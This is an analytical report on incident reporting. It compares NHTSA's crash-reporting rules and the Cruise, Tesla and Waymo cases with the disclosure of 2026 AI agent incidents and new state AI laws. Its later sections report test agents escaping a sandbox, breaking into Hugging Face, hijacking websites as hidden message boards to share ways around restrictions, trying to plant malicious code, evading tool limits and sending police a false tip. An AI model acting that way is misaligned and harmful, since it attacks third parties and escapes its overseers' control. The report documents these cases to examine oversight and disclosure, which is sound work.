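| First amendment | In effect 12 August 2021 | New web portal; same crashes and same information |
| Second amendment | In effect 15 May 2023 | Five days for some less serious crashes; new definition of "engaged" |
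| Third amendment | In effect 16 June 2025 | One-day deadline abolished; $1,000 threshold added; one report per crash usually enough; no monthly report when there is nothing to report |

Losing the one-day deadline probably matters little for finding defects, since an investigation takes months. It could matter more after a crash that calls for taking cars off the road immediately. The third amendment runs until April 2028, and NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it was planning a regulation to make the order permanent.

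### Cruise leaves out the dragging

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over toward the curb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

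Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, but left the dragging out of both that report and the update due after ten days. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met with regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to rely on the full video to show regulators the dragging at those meetings. Connection problems interrupted the playback in some of them, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

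The omission came to light because the crash was recorded and more than one regulator was involved. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the taxis, said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The department said it learned what happened next from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

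In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. The company estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The penalties for the false reports came a year later. In a consent order of September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and required a plan for complying with the crash-reporting order. Cruise also had to report details such as its fleet's size, mileage and traffic violations to the agency for at least two years. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution, under which the government drops the charge if the company keeps to the agreement. Cruise's admission went further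 than the findings of its own reviewers at Quinn Emanuel, who had not found that employees set out to deceive regulators.

The two fines came to $2 million, a small sum for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the California permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The case is good evidence that an event trigger gets a report filed, because Cruise reported the crash within a day, whereas General Motors had taken years to report its ignition switch defect. The trigger doesn't ensure that the first report is complete, but because Cruise had to put its account in writing, prosecutors could charge it over a false document.

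### Tesla updates two million cars

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The investigation at first covered about 765,000 cars. The next month Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot recognize flashing emergency lights in the dark. In October NHTSA asked the company why it had not filed a recall, and pointed out that a maker must report a safety defect even if it fixes it with an update. NHTSA relies on these reports to check repairs.

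In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2.03 million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. Tesla disagreed but issued the recall anyway, much as Ford had done with the Pinto. Tesla added more prominent warnings and extra checks through an over-the-air software update, which it began sending to cars almost immediately.

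NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. The case took 28 months from opening to recall, compared with ten months for the Pinto. Most of the 28 months went into establishing that there was a defect, a step that over-the-air updates don't speed up.

The same month, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works, because it was concerned that updated cars were still crashing. It soon identified 20 such crashes. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional, and drivers could reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not by themselves show that the update failed, since it could have prevented many others. The optional settings are a clearer weakness, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are presumably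 also the most likely to turn off its warnings.

In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three fatal crashes in which federal records listed Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, as engaged. Companies can redact so much of these records that outsiders can't easily tell what went wrong.

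### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had recalled its software three times by summer 2025. It recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck, 672 in June 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 after collisions with gates and chains. The crash-reporting order covers physical impacts like these. Waymo's next three recalls concerned behavior that could be dangerous without any impact.

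The first of these recalls concerned school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo wrote that after stopping or starting to stop for such a bus, its cars sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

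| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the first version of the software that the recall covers |
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo releases a new version |
| 17 November 2025 | All affected vehicles have the update |
| 24 November 2025 | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin, Texas |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files its defect report, covering more than 3,000 vehicles |
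| January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

The software dates are from *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. NHTSA got its early information from outsiders. The agency said it acted on "a media report" about a Waymo that failed to remain stopped near a bus (Michigan Public, 2025). It learned of the Austin incidents from a letter in which the city's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so.

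The crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report any of these incidents unless a car hit something. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to extend the order to near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. The agency said it also watches complaints and the news, which worked in this case, as it opened a case within about ten weeks of the software's release. But passing a stopped school bus is unusually easy to document, because it is illegal, there are usually witnesses, and many buses carry cameras. A car that brakes a little too late for pedestrians on empty streets would leave much less evidence outside the company.

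Waymo finished the update 23 days before it filed the defect report. Like Ford in 1970, Waymo did not have to file that report until it or NHTSA had decided that a safety defect existed. In the same week that NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about Austin, the company announced that it would file a recall (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The timing suggests that the questions hastened the decision, though Waymo may already have been close to deciding.

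Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026, both before it had a final repair. On 6 May it reported that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. By 20 April every affected vehicle already had interim restrictions on driving in bad weather and updated maps. On 12 June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because cars could enter a closed freeway work zone and keep driving at speed. There had been at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo again limited how the cars operated while it developed a remedy.

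A company that operates its own fleet of self-driving cars can stop using a dangerous function at once, whereas Ford in 1978 had no way to stop owners from driving their Pintos while dealers waited for parts. The company therefore has one less excuse for delaying a defect report until the repair is ready.

### Whether the update worked

In an ordinary recall, the main measure of success is the share of vehicles that owners bring in. Waymo owned every vehicle in its school-bus recall and had updated them all before it filed the report. It had no outside owners to notify, and it did not have to notify passengers by letter. Tesla's customers own their cars but did not have to visit a dealer for the update. For both companies, the completion rate is a poor measure of success, because a car can have the new software and still have the fault.

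A mechanic can see the plastic shield under a repaired Pinto. An inspector can confirm a Waymo's software version but not how the car will behave near a school bus, so the regulator has to judge the remedy by the car's behavior in tests or on the road.

NHTSA opened its recall query on Waymo because of school bus safety violations. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

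Unless the incidents after November have a different cause, the update did not fully fix the problem, though it may still have reduced it. The recalled software was on the road for 89 days before Waymo finished the update, and NHTSA opened the query 354 days after that. If the agency counted incidents over that whole period and they had continued at a constant rate, about 80 percent would have come after the update. "Most" could mean a larger or smaller share than that. The count would also depend on the fleet's size, the school holidays and the attention that followed the recall.

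Waymo's reply is hard to assess for similar reasons. A citation requires a police officer or a camera, and the period since March includes the summer, when few school buses run. A better measure would be how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and in what share of those cases they drove past it. Waymo's sensors presumably record most of these encounters, so NHTSA could ask for both numbers.

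A regulator can calculate how much data it needs. If a car fails with probability *p* each time it meets a bus, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to about 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than *p*. To show that its cars drive past fewer than one bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no failures, which a large fleet could manage fairly quickly. For the fault that Cruise recalled, which might have caused a serious crash once in 10 million to 100 million miles, the same test would take 30 million to 300 million miles without a repeat.

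Road data cannot resolve questions about the rarest and worst faults in a reasonable time. Carmakers can replay recorded scenes in simulation or stage them on a track, but the regulator then depends on their choice of scenes unless it runs its own tests. Each new version of the software can also bring back an old fault, so a successful test today is weaker evidence about next year's version than about the current one.

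### Too many reports, and too little in them

Carmakers and safety groups both criticized the crash-reporting order in 2026, when NHTSA sought to renew its approval to collect the data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the industry, objected mainly to the work the order requires. NHTSA estimated that about 110 companies would file 9,574 reports a year and spend 19,208 hours on them, or about 175 hours per company. The Alliance replied that companies also have to check whether each crash they hear of is reportable. Companies sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early-warning rule between 2018 and 2022. Checking that many at half an hour each would take 9,000 hours, so NHTSA's estimate may well be much too low.

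The Alliance wanted to end reporting for Level 2 systems, which were available in roughly half of new 2025 model-year vehicles. It also asked NHTSA to stop collecting reports of minor damage and to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. NHTSA refused. It said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that the 30-second window was needed because drivers need time to take over and may be confused about who is in control. The argument for Level 2 reports is stronger, because without them NHTSA would know less about systems like Autopilot, which private owners use on every kind of road.

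The makers had already won a reduction in duplicate reports. Until 2025, every company connected to a crash had to report it separately, so a carmaker and its software supplier could both file on the same event. The third amendment requires only one report unless the companies have materially different information. It also ended the requirement to report most minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car. NHTSA said it had read thousands of reports and found these crashes less useful for deciding what to investigate. The amendment should help the agency, which has had trouble reading everything it receives.

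Other commenters asked for more information, above all mileage. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has a better record than one with 20 crashes in a million, but the public data would include only the crash counts. The Alliance also complained that the data lack this context, though its own members have the mileage figures. NHTSA answered that the order is meant to give early warning of defects and was never meant to compare companies' safety records, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for individual defects, but without mileage, no one, including NHTSA, can tell from the reports whether a company's crash rate rose after a software update.

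NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a testing and advocacy organization, objected to these redactions, arguing that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, that it allows confidentiality claims for only these items, and that it keeps reviewing them. The law may prevent NHTSA from releasing real trade secrets, but how a car hit someone is seldom a trade secret. Outside researchers would also need the software version to compare crashes before and after a recall.

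Consumer Reports also pointed to a gap in the reporting trigger, since a manufacturer may not learn of a crash promptly. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month afterward, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set it up to detect crashes. Tesla collects much more data, but when NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it noted that Tesla mainly received data on crashes that set off air bags or similar devices. Air bags deploy in only about 18 percent of the crashes that police record.

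Consumer Reports proposed that a company able to monitor its cars should have a duty to look for crashes. NHTSA answered that "notice" already covers information from any source. That does not address the concern, because a company that avoids collecting crash data still receives less information and has less to report. The companies that monitor their cars most closely also appear to have the most crashes. A maker therefore has some control over which events it hears about, even when the reporting duty is triggered by an event.

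NHTSA also rejected a suggestion to have the reports independently verified, because that would delay them. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. The Alliance would accept a single national database if it replaced separate reporting to states and cities. This would save companies work, but it would also remove a check, since California's regulator acted against Cruise before NHTSA did, and a Texas school district documented the incidents that NHTSA raised with Waymo.

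## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they became public

An *AI agent* is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction. Between May and August 2026, agents being trained or tested acted without permission on other people's websites and computers. People in a car crash usually know the make of the car, but a website's owner may not notice an agent, or may be unable to tell whose it is. The public therefore depended on the organizations running the agents to disclose the incidents, or on outsiders to piece the evidence together.

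The table compares four cases. OpenAI and Anthropic are American AI developers, Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models.

| Case in 2026 | When it happened | When those running the agents knew | How they described it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after alerts from 27 June | "an unprecedented cyber incident" | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
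| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Unclear, possibly by 22 June | Apparently as a finding about misalignment | Outside researchers on 4 September |
| Agents under test at AISI act against outsiders | Detected on 28 July | 28 July | "a serious security incident" | AISI on 4 August |
| Anthropic's agents file visa forms | May and August | By 9 October | Less severe than its earlier incidents | Anthropic on 9 October |

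### Hugging Face found the break-in first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement, but did not know which model the agents ran on. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and searched for the answers to the test.

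A later technical report by OpenAI gives the dates on which its staff noticed that something was wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal software store, and take it offline |
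| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the store's software, about a flaw in it |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alert starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and informs Hugging Face |
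| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

According to these dates, OpenAI made the connection while Hugging Face was looking for the culprit, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public a day later. But OpenAI had received its first security alert 23 days before it told Hugging Face anything, and it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

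Different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence, as they had at Ford. One team saw the forbidden internet access in May. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were leaving each other messages in the software store. According to OpenAI, when its incident response leaders dealt with the second alert, they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw within a day of the second alert. Computer security has a long-established practice of reporting a flaw privately to the company that can fix it, so OpenAI's staff knew what to do. They had no comparable routine for agents that had taken over an internal system. The public did not hear about the takeover for another month. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported it on 6 August, based on a conference presentation.

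Other details also came out piecemeal. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's long account with OpenAI's short update of 28 July. In that update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI also clarified that one of the two models involved, which it had called "pre-release" a week earlier, was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

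Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It used AI tools to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, but still could not identify the source of the breach. It learned the source because OpenAI's investigators found credentials that matched the stolen ones. Under a reporting system like NHTSA's hotline, which relies on victims to complain about a named product, Hugging Face would have had no product to name. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about disclosure standards.

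### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. Redwood Research reported that they worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR (2026) noted that the records were incomplete at first and that OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August.

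The reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. They could therefore check what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test in June or told somebody sooner. On those questions, outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as an adviser to OpenAI's outside lawyers.

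An invited review is much better than none, but it is weaker than a review by a regulator that can demand records. METR and Redwood Research could look only at what OpenAI agreed to show them.

### Seventeen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that any visitor can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents there. The agents had used the site as a message board to share answers to their tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

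The blogger Willison set out the main dates from the researchers' report. Agents began posting links on 24 May, and on 2 June a moderator noticed and removed what looked like spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, and they created backup pages when they saw the moderator deleting others. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July. The moderator had the evidence three months before the public did, but had no obvious reason to connect it with an AI company.

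The researchers found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September. The researchers had used public edit histories and server logs to work out that about half the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, that much of the traffic came from a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. They could not see what tasks OpenAI had set or when its managers found out.

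The date on which OpenAI learned of the episode matters most for disclosure, and it remains uncertain. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago". Willison presumes that the activity stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, someone at OpenAI knew 74 days before the story appeared. But the agents' work may have ended that day on its own, and an engineer who stops a misbehaving program may not tell the people who decide on disclosure.

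OpenAI's spokesperson said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This does not explain why OpenAI didn't publish a separate report about the wiki. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

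In its July update, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face case, which involved "a platform-level compromise". OpenAI had worded this carefully enough that it could be true even if the company already knew about thousands of edits to the wiki, which anyone may edit. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. One outside expert considered this attempted hacking, and OpenAI disagreed.

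On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company's statement that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". *Misalignment* is behavior that departs from what a model's developer intended. The statement suggests that OpenAI had treated the wiki as a research finding about how its models behave, to publish when it would be useful to other researchers, rather than as an event that outsiders needed to hear about promptly.

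Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received a report on the wiki incident from OpenAI but would not say when, and that no American law had required OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* judged that the incident did not fit cleanly into either of the code's relevant categories, security breaches and serious harm.

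### The framework OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework on 5 September and published one on 16 September. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more than ten other websites that the agents had used for messages.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which cases the company will report, how it will decide and what each report will contain. OpenAI published it with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the company was also introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety issues. Such a process could help with the problem of May and June, when one team's observations did not reach the people in charge.

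The framework is voluntary. OpenAI decides whether a case qualifies and can change the criteria. Ford similarly decided whether it had a defect, but a regulator could overrule it. Still, six reports in one day is a real change for a company that had kept quiet about the wiki two weeks earlier, and outsiders can compare its later conduct with them.

### The British institute reported itself in a week

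On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reported, and published its findings on 4 August.

AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, Scientific American reported. AISI notified the affected users and businesses and committed to an independent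 review with METR, according to Information Security Buzz.

The institute called this a serious security incident although it knew of no harm. OpenAI knew of no serious harm from the wiki either, and told the public nothing. Inserting malicious code into other people's software is worse than filling a dormant wiki with notes, but the amount of harm did not determine which case became public first.

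AISI had less to lose because it sells no models, its job is to find their dangers, and the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It did have to admit that its own controls had failed, but Hugging Face and OpenAI had made that easier by going first.

### Anthropic's account comes in stages

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. PBS reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations during testing. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period and models those runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. The office also pressed for details of which events Anthropic had disclosed to governments, victims or the public.

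Anthropic published a further account on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

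The forms included 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. The agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and adds that officials had processed none of them when the mistake came to light. In another case, a Claude model sent police a made-up tip about a homicide, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026).

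The public learned of the May application more than four months after the agent filed it, and of the August ones after at least 39 days. Part of that time may have passed before Anthropic noticed the applications. The pattern is still awkward, because 19 of the 20 applications came after Anthropic had publicly admitted in July that its test agents were reaching real systems. Either Anthropic had not yet updated its controls, or they did not cover such an ordinary mistake.

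Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those it reported in July and September, and judged that they had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair based on the evidence of a few unprocessed forms. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are better reasons than those behind most of the redactions in NHTSA's crash reports, but withholding the details makes Anthropic's rating hard for anyone else to check.

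The White House reacted more strongly than one might expect from Anthropic's rating. Its AI task force, which President Trump had created on 4 October, demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by their agents and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". The demand is not a statute, however, and it is unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring it.

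After the Hugging Face case became public, people searched for older incidents and found them. Anthropic searched its test runs, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' past work, and the Nightingale researchers searched the open web. AI companies keep records of what their agents did, so they can often replay past incidents, which Ford could not do with its cars' collisions. A company that says it knew of no earlier incidents may therefore simply not have searched for them.

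### An internal label, at Ford and at OpenAI

Because Ford's recall group did not treat the Pinto's tank as a defect, Ford had nothing to report. Labeling the wiki case "misalignment" seems to have had a similar effect at OpenAI. A security incident would have set off a known routine of containing the damage, notifying the victim and often making an announcement, while a research finding could wait. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself wrote that agents' behavior may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Nobody at either company needed to order a cover-up for outsiders to remain uninformed.

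The comparison rests on more direct evidence for Ford than for OpenAI. Gioia, Ford's former recall coordinator, wrote about the votes first-hand, but outsiders have to infer OpenAI's reasoning from a short public statement and anonymous sources whose account the company partly disputes.

The harm was also much smaller than in the Pinto case. People had died in Pinto fires, but nobody died because of the wiki, and the main known victim was a moderator who had to delete a lot of material. Ford had sold its cars to the public, while OpenAI's agents were working on tasks the company had set them. A fault in an internal experiment is not obviously a product safety failure, and a developer that announced every odd thing its models did in training would make the serious cases harder to notice. This defense is weaker because the experiment did not stay internal. The wiki's owner and moderator had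 not agreed to take part, just as drivers who share the road with a self-driving car under test have not agreed to the test.

The wiki story also became public within months, whereas the Pinto recall took years. OpenAI deserves only some of the credit for the speed, because the agents had left their messages where anyone could read them. The message board in OpenAI's own software store dates from the same month as the first wiki posts, but no outsider could have come across it. The public learned of it only because some of the agents that used it later broke into Hugging Face.

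## Incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but state officials said the break-in fell below its threshold. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a reportable incident the same way, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. There is no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the event also exposes personal data, harms consumers or affects investors.

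### From a veto to three laws

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required leading AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and maintain a kill switch. Newsom then convened a working group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report has a chapter on adverse-event reporting, a term from medicine. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group recommended incident reporting as a near-term priority, along with transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener tried to write those recommendations into law with a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.

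In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed California's terms, which gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if one had definitely occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated the deadline down to 72 hours and required companies to report even if they only reasonably believed an incident had occurred. Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026), ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

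### What a developer must report

All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for not reporting them.

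The table draws on the texts of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois effective date comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
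|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after deciding that one occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
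| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Employee protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also cover whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. By contrast, NHTSA's order required Cruise to update its first crash report after ten days.

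The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that hasn't yet decided whether an event qualifies can argue that it has discovered nothing reportable. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company has the relevant facts, whatever it concludes from them. That rule improves on Ford's duty in the 1970s, which depended on Ford's own finding of a defect.

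Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Like an early-warning report, the summary is due on a schedule rather than after an event. But it contains the company's conclusions instead of raw signals, and a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if the law sets no minimum standard for risk assessments, a duty to report them gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less thoroughly.

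### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, and two of its four categories depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

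- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The next table applies each category to the Hugging Face break-in, following Arnold and Llerena's analysis. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

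| Category | What must have happened | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, or unauthorized access or changes to them | Someone died or was injured as a result | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk came true and caused harm | No injuries and limited financial damage |
| Loss of control | Someone died or was injured as a result | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
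| Deception of the developer | The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm, and the threshold is high. A company whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt. On a strict reading, the laws would not require a developer to report that its model had helped someone build a weapon that killed 40 people, because the death toll is too low to count as a catastrophe and the developer never lost control of the model.

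The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, so it doesn't widen the range of events that developers must report. Except in cases of deception or of property damage above $1 billion, someone must already have been hurt before a developer has to warn the authorities of an imminent risk to people.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Only the deception category could cover the break-in, and only if all three of its conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July when little was public, thought it unclear whether the break-in met them all.

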